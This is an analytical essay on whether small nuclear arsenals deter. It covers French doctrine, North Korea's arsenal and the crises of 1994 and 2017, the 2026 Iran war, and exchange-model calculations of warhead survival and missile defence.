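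French planners found some reassurance in the 18 missile silos on the Plateau d'Albion, in the south-east. The 1972 defence White Paper presented the silos' vulnerability as an advantage, comparing them to a goat that a shepherd ties up to lure wolves. To destroy them, the Soviet Union would have to hit French soil with many nuclear weapons, and no president could then mistake the attack for something minor or easily refuse to respond. France worked out this theory only after deciding to build the silos. The theory also depends on other weapons surviving to retaliate, which France had on its submarines.

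The Gaullist reply is fairly convincing if France faces an all-out nuclear attack, but much weaker if an invasion stops at the Rhine or a strike spares its cities.

### France and the American alliance

France left NATO's integrated command but stayed in the alliance, so a Soviet attack on it would almost certainly have meant war with the United States as well. Tertrais says there was no conceivable case in which France would have faced Moscow alone. Poirier and General Guy Méry, the chief of staff in the later 1970s, both accepted that deterrence of the strong by the weak might not work in a contest between France and the Soviet Union alone.

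De Gaulle even counted on drawing the Americans in. He doubted that they would use nuclear weapons for Europe in time, and privately described the French force as the "starter" that would set off the American one. He said France would be as dangerous as a man walking through an ammunition store with a lighter.

French strategists also argued that their weapons could leave the Soviet Union at a disadvantage against the United States, as British officials had argued with the original Moscow criterion.

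The French record is therefore poor evidence of how well a small arsenal deters on its own. The Soviet Union never attacked France, but it also had to fear the American arsenal, and it never singled France out as it did China in 1969. The French government knew the problem in detail and strongly wanted independence, yet it still relied on American weapons to make its own more credible.

### More warheads and more partners

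Macron has given European allies a larger place in French nuclear policy. In a televised address in March 2025, he proposed a debate on protecting them with the French deterrent. That July, he and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, stated in the Northwood Declaration that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base, Macron announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence".

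Under this policy, allies join French nuclear exercises and may temporarily host French strategic aircraft. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as possible hosts. Höller's *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (2026) reports that a nuclear-capable Rafale jet visited a German base near Cologne in the summer. By late October, France had ten partners and British fighters had joined French jets on a simulated nuclear mission, according to EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026). Ruitenberg's *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise* (2026) describes a November exercise without real nuclear weapons, which the French and Swedish defence ministries said was not directed at any country.

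Macron has not given the partners a say in planning or in the decision to fire. The French research institute Ifri (2026) notes that he also called a "rigid guarantee" imprudent. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes his approach as an update of Gaullist policy, while *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) describes it as a break with four decades of French practice.

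French doctrine has changed less than the second view suggests. In 1964 de Gaulle secretly told his commanders that France should feel threatened as soon as an enemy entered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg. But Poland and Sweden are farther from Paris, and de Gaulle built his force on the belief that no country would risk its survival for another. The United States also still matters to the plan. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges that forward deterrence depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing.

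The increase in warheads bears more directly on how many are enough. French governments have long described their policy as "strict sufficiency", meaning enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage, without seeking overkill or parity with larger powers. *Time for Strategic Clarity*, from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, maintains that France still sizes its arsenal this way and does not measure it against other countries' nuclear or conventional forces. It also says the force is adapting to closer cooperation between Russia, North Korea and China.

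These statements can be consistent. If Russian defences improve, France must launch more warheads for the same number to arrive, and deterring several hostile states at once may take more warheads than deterring one. With about 290 warheads against Russia's 4,400, France is clearly not pursuing parity. But Macron also gave a broader reason, which could justify an arsenal of almost any size. The Washington Examiner's *Macron goes nuclear with increases to French warhead arsenal* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In order to be free, we must be feared," and he added that to be feared France must be powerful.

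French officials still profess "strict sufficiency", but outsiders can no longer learn much about the arsenal from the term. Macron's planned increase in the arsenal is the first since 1992, as CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* notes, and he did not say how large it would be. France has also stopped publishing its total, so outsiders have no official figure to compare with the principle.

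## North Korea against the United States

The French force always had the American arsenal behind it. North Korea has defence treaties with China and Russia, but neither country has publicly promised to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. North Korea has about 60 warheads, while the United States, its main adversary, has 3,700. American officials have also more than once considered attacking North Korea, so its history comes closer than France's to a test of a small arsenal.

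### The arsenal since 2006

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, with a yield of less than a kiloton, and carried out five more tests by September 2017. One outside estimate from around 2015 put the arsenal at 10 to 16 weapons, and it has grown at least threefold since then.

The purpose of North Korea's arsenal has also widened. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine under Kim Jong Un* (McEachern, 2020), Kim Jong Il, who ruled until 2011, mainly wanted an existential deterrent to prevent an invasion like that of Iraq. His son Kim Jong Un also wanted to raise the country's standing and protect its freedom of action. He ordered thermonuclear weapons, submarine-launched missiles, and missiles accurate enough to hit military targets.

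North Korea's long-range missiles are meant to threaten the United States. It first flight-tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, and DW lists the solid-fuelled Hwasong-20 among the systems North Korea presented in 2025. Crews don't have to fuel a solid-fuelled missile before launch, so an attacker has less time to hit it in the open. The shorter-range ballistic and cruise missiles are meant for use against South Korea. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes exercises in which North Korean units simulated nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. Han thinks the long-range missiles are meant to make Washington hesitate to intervene while the shorter-range missiles put pressure on Seoul. A force with both purposes goes well beyond minimal deterrence, because retaliation against a few American cities would not require battlefield weapons.

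### Why the counts differ

Several people and institutions have published estimates of the arsenal, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Who gave the estimate | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, August 2026 | 57 | None given |
| Ahn Gyu-back, South Korean defence minister, August 2026 | 80 to 120 | A private research institute |
| SIPRI, January 2026 | About 60 assembled | Material for at least 30 more |
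| US Congressional Research Service, May 2025 | About 50 assembled | Outside experts, who thought there was material for up to 90 in all |
| Han, July 2026 | 60 to 100 | Published estimates |

The Congressional Research Service's figures come from *特朗普：朝鲜拥有57枚核武器* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Trump's number appears in The Korea Times' *Trump says N. Korea has 57 nuclear weapons, plans to meet Kim* (2026).

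Much of the gap between Trump's and Ahn's figures may come from the difference between finished weapons and the material to make them. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has 60 assembled warheads, which is close to Trump's figure, and material for 30 more. The total of 90 is within Ahn's range. The two men may not have been using official estimates. The Korea Times reported that Ahn later said he had been quoting the private institute. Officials in both countries rarely give numbers, partly because the numbers are secret and partly because giving one can sound like accepting North Korea as a nuclear state.

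Production is also hard to measure because centrifuges can enrich uranium inside ordinary-looking buildings, whereas satellites can watch the reactor that produces plutonium. Han cites assessments that North Korea can make enough material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year, depending on their design. Analysts who agreed on the total in 2023 could therefore have had estimates that differed by 33 weapons by 2026.

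Uncertainty about the size of its arsenal gives North Korea some protection. An attacker that believed Trump's figure of 57 weapons and destroyed that many could still face 63 more if the top of Ahn's range, 120, were correct.

### Retaliation without Kim

None of these weapons would help much if an attacker could prevent their use by killing Kim. South Korea has openly prepared to try, with "Kill Chain" and "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation" plans that call for precision strikes on North Korea's missile launchers and leadership.

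In September 2022 North Korea passed a law that addresses this threat. According to Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, Kim alone decides on nuclear use unless an attack endangers his command and control. In that case, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. "Automatically" does not necessarily mean by machine, and the analyst Ankit Panda suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that a senior official might authorise the strike if Kim were dead.

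The law also permits North Korea to use nuclear weapons first. Kim may do so if he judges that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming, or to take the initiative in a war. A commentary from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, compares these conditions with Russia's 2020 doctrine and finds them much the same, except that North Korea openly declares it will pre-empt. Cho and Petrovics (2022) argue that North Korea gains from leaving others unsure whether it would strike first or only retaliate, since an adversary then has to prepare for both.

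North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023 and revised the constitution again on 23 March 2026. The document had been offline for two and a half years before the new text appeared in November (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). Its publication confirmed earlier reports of the changes (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). The new text drops the goal of reunification with the South. It also explicitly gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, and lets him delegate their use to a "state nuclear command organization".

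Article 89 of North Korea's constitution, the passage on nuclear command quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), only permits delegation of that command. The automatic-strike clause is in the 2022 law, but some news reports, including IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, said that the constitution orders an automatic strike if Kim dies.

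Both texts are meant to raise the attacker's estimate of p, the chance of retaliation. The 2022 clause is meant to convince an attacker that killing Kim would trigger a nuclear launch rather than prevent one. Delegation addresses a separate risk, that mobile launchers hiding in remote areas may lose contact with the capital.

Davenport points out, however, that the law, passed by a largely symbolic legislature, would hardly stop Kim from changing course. A dictator who fears his own officers also has good reason not to give them the power to launch. The Institute for the Study of War recognizes this tension and doesn't claim to know whether Kim would delegate that power. But an attacker cannot be sure either, and if it has much to lose, a modest suspicion that an officer has standing orders to launch may be enough to stop it.

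Such orders also increase the risk of war by mistake. If communications failed during a crisis, the officers might take the failure for an attack.

### 1994: restraint before the first test

The United States came close to bombing North Korea's nuclear programme twelve years before its first nuclear test. In 1992 international inspectors found evidence that North Korea had secretly separated plutonium at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. North Korea refused the inspectors access to suspicious sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from building nuclear weapons. By June 1994 the Clinton administration had plans to strike Yongbyon.

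President Clinton's advisers had told him in May that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul from just across the border. Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president, summoned the American ambassador and pleaded with him to stop the planned strikes. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) takes this account from Kim's memoir, in which he takes credit for persuading Clinton to call off the strikes at the last moment.

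He probably claimed too much. Clinton had not ordered an attack, and the crisis eased when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that month and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze its nuclear programme. Fourteen years later, Kim Young-sam privately told an American diplomat that he regretted opposing the strike.

The 1994 casualty estimates were for a conventional war, and they would have been just as discouraging if North Korea had had no plutonium. American intelligence thought it might already have enough for one or two bombs. In the decision rule, North Korea's artillery reduced B, the net gain from attacking, as the prospect of guerrilla war in China may have done for Moscow in 1969. North Korea also offered Clinton a way to get some of what he wanted without fighting.

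A commentary in 19FortyFive, an online defence magazine, says the United States came close to striking North Korea in 1994, 2003 and 2017, and considers 1994 the most feasible occasion. By 2003, President George W. Bush had included North Korea among his main enemies, but his army was occupied with the Iraq war.

### 2017: the preventive war that did not happen

By 2017 North Korea had tested five nuclear devices and was about to test its sixth and largest. SIPRI estimated that it had 10 to 20 warheads, while a leaked American intelligence estimate put the number at up to 60. That July North Korea tested two missiles that might be able to reach the continental United States. In August Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and his national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, said the options included a preventive war. Officials then discussed a limited strike, which newspapers called a "bloody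 nose", meant to hurt North Korea without starting a full war.

The United States did not strike, and in 2018 Trump met Kim instead. Kelly (2025), in *Israel’s Air Campaign Against Iran Is Exactly Why N Korea Built Nukes*, treats the unfulfilled threat as one of three recent demonstrations that nuclear weapons are irreplaceable. Toda Peace Institute's *Tehran, Caracas, why not Pyongyang?* more cautiously concludes that Kim's gamble on deterrence arguably succeeded, but adds that his missiles drew Trump's attention in the first place. China's arsenal may have attracted Soviet threats in 1969 in the same way.

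Statements from Trump's own circle support more than one explanation. Steve Bannon, then his chief strategist, told a journalist in August 2017 that there was no military solution because conventional weapons could kill millions of people in Seoul in the first half hour. His estimate was far too high, but the threat he described was artillery, not nuclear weapons. In January 2018, Victor Cha, whom the White House had considered for ambassador to Seoul, criticized the logic of a limited strike. He asked why a small attack would deter Kim from retaliating if Kim was too reckless to be deterred by America's existing strength. That argument applies whether the retaliation is conventional or nuclear.

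Trump may also have been bluffing. North Korea's weapons did not prevent serious talk of an attack in 2017. They may have helped prevent the attack itself, but this cannot be confirmed without records of the decision.

American planners changed how they treated North Korea. In May 2022 the US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, held its first symposium on nuclear deterrence devoted to North Korea. Earlier symposiums of this kind had covered only Russia and China, according to IPUS's *The Strategic Implications of Recent Iran Developments* (2025).

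### The war on Iran

Iran had a missile force, underground facilities and an advanced nuclear programme, but no nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 Trump joined Israel in a much larger war while American and Iranian negotiators were still talking. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint. The Stimson Center quotes Trump telling Iranians that once the bombing ended they should "take over your government".

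Iran retaliated against at least 13 countries, and its government survived. The conflict was still unresolved in November, when Altman (2026) explained in *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?* why an American nuclear attack would be absurd.

Iran's partial progress towards a bomb did not protect it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that from 2023 to 2025 its growing nuclear capability coincided with less security. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, Iran stopped near the threshold and misjudged Washington's willingness to join an Israeli attack, whereas North Korea largely avoided delays in building weapons. A state that is close to a bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack and has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

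Bruce Bennett, a defence analyst who has written on Korea for RAND, worries mainly that Kim Jong Un may now find it harder to believe the American promise that any North Korean nuclear attack would end his regime (*What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, 2026). The United States hit about 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. Both had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were and killed many of them, yet the structure of government held. Bennett thinks American intelligence on Kim will almost certainly never be that good. His evidence also makes a first strike on the leadership less attractive, because if officials can keep a government running after its leader's death, they may also be able to carry out his orders to launch.

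Attacks on Iran's missiles had mixed results. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* stresses that dispersed mobile launchers and buried depots kept the attackers from destroying the whole missile force. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Iran War with Shashank* credits the attackers with substantially reducing Iran's rate of fire by mid-March, after some 6,000 strikes. That reduction was valuable when the missiles carried conventional explosives, but an equally successful campaign against North Korea might still let a nuclear warhead through.

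### Which cause did the work

Setting the three cases side by side shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of the bomb.

| | North Korea, 1994 | North Korea, 2017 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None tested | At least 10 | None |
| Conventional retaliation | Artillery in range of Seoul | The same, plus missiles | Missiles and drones in range of Israel and the Gulf |
| Most exposed ally | Against attack | Against attack | Took part in the attack |
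| Great power with a defence treaty | China | China | None |
| Result | No attack | No attack | Attack |

The United States did not attack North Korea, which had nuclear weapons, in 2017, but in 2026 it attacked a country that had none. This is consistent with the view that small arsenals deter. However, the United States also did not attack North Korea in 1994, and every non-nuclear condition that might have protected North Korea then was still present in 2017.

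Park and Kidron give most weight to the role of America's regional ally. They argue that Israel's willingness to use force and accept the consequences stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran, while three successive South Korean presidents refused to consider war. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that no country with Israel's influence presses Washington to attack North Korea, that no strong American lobby wants its government overthrown, and that Trump has kept up his personal relationship with Kim. These differences are real but not fully separate from North Korea's power to retaliate, since South Korea objects to war because it would suffer most from it. Park and Kidron themselves call a strike on North Korea hardly thinkable today because it would almost certainly bring a nuclear response.

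Conventional retaliation explains much of North Korea's ability to deter the United States, particularly before it had nuclear weapons. *Honest Candor*, a paper from the Vandenberg Coalition, a hawkish American advocacy group, credits North Korea's conventional forces with shielding its nuclear programme while it grew. Iran tried to use its missiles and drones in the same way and failed. The threat to Seoul is worse than any Iran could make, because about half of South Korea's people live in or near the capital. Even so, Iran's failure weakens the claim that artillery alone would deter any American president. In 2026, Trump accepted Iranian retaliation against more than a dozen countries. Most of the losses fell on non-Americans, whereas a long-range nuclear missile could put American cities at risk.

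Kim doesn't seem ready to rely on nuclear weapons alone. In May 2026 he ordered more long-range artillery for the border, aimed at Seoul and the headquarters of the American forces in Korea.

China's position must have discouraged an invasion, since Chinese troops fought the Americans in Korea in 1950. In August 2017 an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times said that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired first, but should prevent the United States and South Korea from overthrowing the North Korean government. This is a stronger reason not to invade than not to bomb a few missile sites. Han thinks that China now values the arsenal as a counterweight to American influence, and that North Korea's treaty with Russia amounts to an alliance.

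In 1994, American planners knew where the Yongbyon nuclear complex was, so poor intelligence mattered little. It matters far more now that North Korea's weapons may be in tunnels or on trucks, which makes it hard to tell how much of American restraint is due to the arsenal and how much to poor intelligence.

The least convincing explanation for American restraint is that the United States has little to gain by attacking North Korea. *Miscellanea* (2026), from the military historian's blog ACOUP, argues that Iran was not a major strategic priority either, and that invading it was practically impossible. The United States attacked Iran anyway. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes an editor of The Economist who counted five American reasons for the war: Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles, its violence against its own people, a wish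 for regime change and old grievances. All five could apply to North Korea, whose missiles can fly farther than Iran's.

Most likely, artillery and South Korean opposition protected North Korea first, and nuclear weapons later added to that protection. No president has tested the nuclear deterrent without the other two in place. The war on Iran makes that deterrent look more valuable than it did before 2026, because the war shows that an American president may attack despite the harm to allies. It does not show how many warheads North Korea needs to deter an attack. Even in 2017, SIPRI estimated that North Korea had only 10 to 20.

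### What the weapons have not stopped

Since 2006 nobody has invaded North Korea, bombed its nuclear sites or openly tried to overthrow its government by force, but lesser pressure has continued. The weapons themselves brought on United Nations sanctions, which were first imposed over the 2006 test and became harsher after later ones. Han still wants Seoul and Washington to keep the sanctions in place as leverage. Some enforcement has weakened, but more because of Russia than because of North Korea's warheads. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored violations.

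The United States and South Korea have also continued their military exercises, which have included rehearsals for killing North Korea's leaders. Soon after the 2022 law passed, the United States promised to keep sending bombers, ships and other strategic forces to the region. The new doctrine therefore led to more of the activity North Korea objects to.

In August 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to cut short joint exercises with South Korea, calling the message they sent "totally inappropriate and hostile". A few days later he told reporters that he planned to meet Kim that year and that it was good to get on with him because he had 57 very powerful weapons. This is fairly direct evidence that the arsenal affects how at least one president treats North Korea. But Trump had long been sceptical of the exercises, and a successor could restore them.

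Kim has also won little formal acceptance. When a South Korean legislator asked Ahn whether his government recognised the North as a nuclear power, he answered, "We can never officially acknowledge that."

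## Calculations of how many warheads survive and get through

Analysts have no real disarming strike to study, so they usually use an exchange model, which follows the first strike and the retaliation step by step, to estimate how many weapons would survive. They can calculate the effects of explosions on concrete fairly precisely, but they can estimate what the attacker knows much less precisely, and this accounts for most of the disagreement over the results.

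### How an exchange model works

The analyst first lists the weaker state's weapons and where they are likely to be when the attack arrives: in silos, in garrisons, on the road, in port or at sea. The analyst then assigns the attacker's warheads to those targets and calculates each target's chance of surviving. The retaliation consists of the surviving weapons that launch successfully, get through missile defences and detonate.

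For a silo, the calculation needs two distances. The lethal radius, R, is how close a warhead must explode to destroy the silo. The typical miss distance, C, is the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the warheads land. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²).

If a warhead's lethal radius equals its miss distance, it has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. Halving the miss distance raises the chance to 94 per cent. Getting the same improvement from a bigger bomb would take eight times the yield, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. If only 90 per cent of missiles work, one of the more accurate warheads has an 84 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and two on separate missiles have a 98 per cent chance.

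A truck-mounted missile may have moved since the attacker last saw it. Suppose, for illustration, that the truck can drive at 50 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. Thirty minutes after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere within 25 kilometres, and the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to cover that circle. After six minutes, one warhead would be enough. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker. But these times include the warhead's flight, so the attacker has to watch the launcher almost continuously or guess where it is going.

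A missile submarine is even harder to destroy. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous systems and nuclear risk, searchers who find one must keep track of it until a ship or aircraft with suitable weapons comes within range.

Modellers can roughly estimate R, C and reliability from physics and test flights. But no public source gives the probability that the United States knows where a particular Chinese missile truck is at a particular hour, so they have to assume one, and that assumption can determine the result. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and an attacker destroys 98 per cent of those it finds. If the attacker finds them all, one survives on average. If it has only an 80 per cent chance of finding each, about 11 survive.

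### A first strike that might succeed

The best-known claim that a disarming strike on a major nuclear power could work comes from Lieber and Press (2006) in *The End of MAD?* (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other no matter who shoots first). They used a simple exchange model to argue that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning it could conceivably disarm Russia's and China's long-range forces with a first strike. American weapons had steadily improved, while Russia's force had shrunk and decayed and China's was modernising very slowly.

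*Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a commentary on a website about Russia's nuclear forces, stressed that the claim covers every Russian launcher. That is a demanding standard against a large arsenal. If an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 500 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is less than 1 per cent. With 50 launchers, that chance rises to about 60 per cent.

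A Pentagon official denied that the United States was seeking a first-strike capability and pointed to the cuts it was making in its forces. This reply addressed American intentions but did not challenge the calculation. Blair and Yali (2006), in *Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, stressed the irreducible risk that a first strike might fail unexpectedly. They criticized Lieber and Press for doubting that this risk alone would stop American leaders. This disagreement is about how much risk a president would accept, which exchange models cannot calculate.

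Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, called the conclusion about China "fatally flawed" because it depended on perfect American intelligence. In a model, perfect intelligence means that the attacker finds every weapon, so survival depends only on the accuracy and reliability of the attacker's weapons. This assumption is nearly true for silos that satellites have photographed, but much less so for missiles on trucks and submarines.

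Lieber and Press later answered part of this objection. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they wrote that their earlier work had understated how much American counterforce had improved. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argues that the computer revolution has weakened hardening and concealment, the traditional ways states protect their weapons, because accurate warheads can destroy hardened targets and better remote sensing can find concealed ones.

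The 2017 article presents strong evidence on accuracy. Inside Science, reporting on it, gives a submarine-launched missile an 80 per cent chance of destroying a hardened target, up from less than 10 per cent in 1985. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief based on the same article, puts the chance of destroying a silo at about 90 per cent. The two figures may refer to different warheads. A simple calculation for an attack with two warheads on every silo shows that the difference between them matters less than the change since 1985.

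| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Survivors out of 200 silos | Survivors out of 350 silos |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 162 | 284 |
| 80% | 8 | 14 |
| 90% | 2 | 3 or 4 |

China has recently built or started building about 350 new missile silos. If it relied on them alone and waited for an attack to land before retaliating, between 3 and 14 silos might survive, and some of those could be empty.

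The argument that remote sensing makes weapons easier to find is weaker. Satellites can now take pictures at many visible and invisible wavelengths, which makes some camouflage less useful, but the weaker state can adapt. In a 2018 letter on the American Physical Society's website, critics complained that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in hiding weapons with progress in finding them. Launchers may become more varied, and sensor networks may be vulnerable to electronic attack or anti-satellite weapons. The critics also thought it too broad to say that conventional weapons can destroy most types of nuclear target.

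Finding one mobile launcher is also much easier than finding them all. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that an attacker would need to find, fix and track all of a country's mobile launchers, and process the information fast enough to use it in a strike. *A Primer on Analyzing Nuclear Competitions* (2019) notes that China's road-mobile missiles and hardened underground sites could blunt an American attack. On this evidence, Lieber and Press are probably right that known silos no longer offer much protection, but they have not shown that an attacker could find every mobile launcher.

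### Wu's model of China's retaliation

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. By 2010, China had added the road-mobile DF-31A to its few silo-based DF-5s. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group that campaigns on nuclear weapons and other issues, estimates that China had about 155 warheads for its land-based missiles around 2010. About 50 of those missiles could reach the continental United States.

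Wu found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured", even though he rejects the assumption of perfect intelligence that he blames for Lieber and Press's result. In 2013 he had been reasonably confident that the United States could not count on destroying every Chinese weapon. The two judgments are consistent because neither country could be sure whether China would be able to retaliate.

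Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. That follows only if Chinese leaders chose to accept such an exposed force, and Fravel and Medeiros dispute that they did. Wu's latest case is from 2010, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since.

### The chance that at least one arrives

Retaliation that is far from assured can still be likely. Suppose a state has N weapons. Each has a chance s of surviving the first strike, and each survivor has a chance q of arriving. (Here q covers launch, penetration and detonation together.) The chance that any given weapon arrives is sq, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − sq. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that all N fail is (1 − sq)^N. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore

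1 − (1 − sq)^N.

With 50 weapons, and a 50 per cent chance that each survivor arrives, the results are:

| Chance that each weapon survives | Average number arriving | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 5% | 1.25 | 72% |
| 1% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.025 | 2.5% |

A strike that destroys 95 per cent of an arsenal would still leave the attacker with a 72 per cent chance of being hit. A Chinese planner would not call retaliation assured at those odds, but an American president could hardly ignore the risk. If the strike destroys 99 per cent, the chance falls to 22 per cent. That is far more than the 1 per cent needed to deter an attacker who values the loss at 100 times the gain, but well below the 50 per cent needed when the gain is worth half the loss.

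A state can make up for a low survival rate by building more weapons, but the number needed rises steeply as survival falls. For a 90 per cent chance of landing at least one warhead, it needs about eight weapons if half survive, 91 if 5 per cent survive and 460 if only 1 per cent do. Raising the survival rate from 1 to 5 per cent therefore reduces the number needed by 369.

### When the weapons share one weakness

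These results depend heavily on the assumption that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. If 50 weapons each have an independent 15 per cent chance of surviving, 7.5 survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 3 in 10,000.

The attacker might instead have a search method with a 70 per cent chance of exposing every weapon at once. No weapons survive if it works, and half of them, or 25, survive if it fails. The average is again 7.5 (30 per cent of 25), but the chance that any weapon survives is only about 30 per cent. A table listing only the average would make the two forces look the same.

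Several weaknesses could have this effect. The attacker may have broken the codes that all the launchers use, or learned to recognise a signal that every launch truck gives off. It may have an informant in the headquarters that plans the dispersal. It might also hit, rather than the missiles, the few depots where a state such as China keeps most of its warheads.

Adding more weapons of the same kind does not solve this problem. Doubling the force to 100 raises the average number of survivors to 15 but leaves the chance of any survivor at 30 per cent. Adding a different kind of weapon helps more. If the state also had submarines, and the attacker had an independent 70 per cent chance of finding them all, the chance that at least one weapon survived would rise to 51 per cent. This figure assumes that the attacker could not find both forces by breaking a single code.

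How much the shared weakness reduces deterrence depends on how the attacker counts damage. A leader who thought losing 25 cities was 25 times as bad as losing one would fear both forces equally, since the average number of cities lost is the same. Bundy's leader, for whom losing one city is already a catastrophe, would see a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe in attacking the force with the shared weakness and near-certain catastrophe in attacking the other, so he would be much more tempted to attack the first.

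Neither outside analysts nor the weaker state can easily estimate the 70 per cent figure. A government that has found a way to track its adversary's missiles will try hard to keep the method secret, because an adversary that learned of it could change its codes, trucks or routes.

### Interceptors and decoys

An attacker need not destroy every weapon in a first strike if its missile defences can shoot down some of those left. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined this combination, known as damage limitation, as a possible American strategy against China. In the formula, defences lower q, the chance that a surviving warhead arrives. Only the product sq matters, so a force with 5 per cent survival and a 10 per cent chance of arrival has the same 22 per cent chance of landing a warhead as one with 1 per cent survival and a 50 per cent chance of arrival.

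The fullest public assessment of American defences against North Korea is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a revision of a 2022 report by physicists and engineers. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its engines would burn for three to five minutes, its warhead would then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the final descent through the atmosphere would last less than a minute.

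The United States has 44 interceptors that could protect the whole country, 40 in Alaska and four in California. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) gives the same total. Each interceptor is designed to collide with a warhead in space. Because an interceptor may miss, crews would fire four or five at every object that could be a warhead, so the 44 can engage at most 11 objects.

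One missile could present that many objects. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in the near-vacuum of space, so North Korea could put the warhead inside one aluminium-coated balloon and release ten empty ones beside it. It could also scatter radar-reflecting chaff or break up the missile's last stage, as it has shown it can do with a rocket stage. A one-megaton nuclear explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would also work, because it would leave a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across, and radars would have trouble tracking anything behind it.

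In 20 tests since 1999, the interceptors have hit their targets 11 times. If each has an independent 55 per cent chance, four fired at the same warhead will stop it 96 per cent of the time. With four fired at each warhead, an attack with ten warheads and no decoys would still have about a 34 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

Firing four interceptors at one warhead helps only if they fail for different reasons. If they share a design flaw, or all home in on the same decoy balloon, the second, third and fourth add nothing. Assuming that failures are independent therefore makes missile defences look better than they are, just as it can make a small arsenal look safer than it is.

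The test conditions were also easy. In every successful intercept, the sun lit the target against a dark background. Only two tests used simulated warheads from missiles of intercontinental range, and by 2021 none had included complex countermeasures. The testers made any decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once.

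The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, and says the system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists accept that it may have some ability against such an attack, and disagree with the office mainly about how long North Korea's countermeasures would stay simple. They expect American defences to remain weak for 15 years, but that forecast could prove wrong if new sensors, perhaps aided by AI, could tell warheads from balloons.

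Other systems could add layers of missile defence. In November 2020 a Navy ship near Hawaii destroyed an intercontinental-range target with an SM-3 IIA, an interceptor meant for shorter-range missiles. The conditions were highly favourable, and the ship had to move to a better position to make the shot. The Navy planned to have 60 suitable ships by 2023, which could carry scores or hundreds of these interceptors. The Army's THAAD system protects areas about the size of a military base, and nobody has tested it against a long-range warhead. The Heritage Foundation counts eight THAAD batteries.

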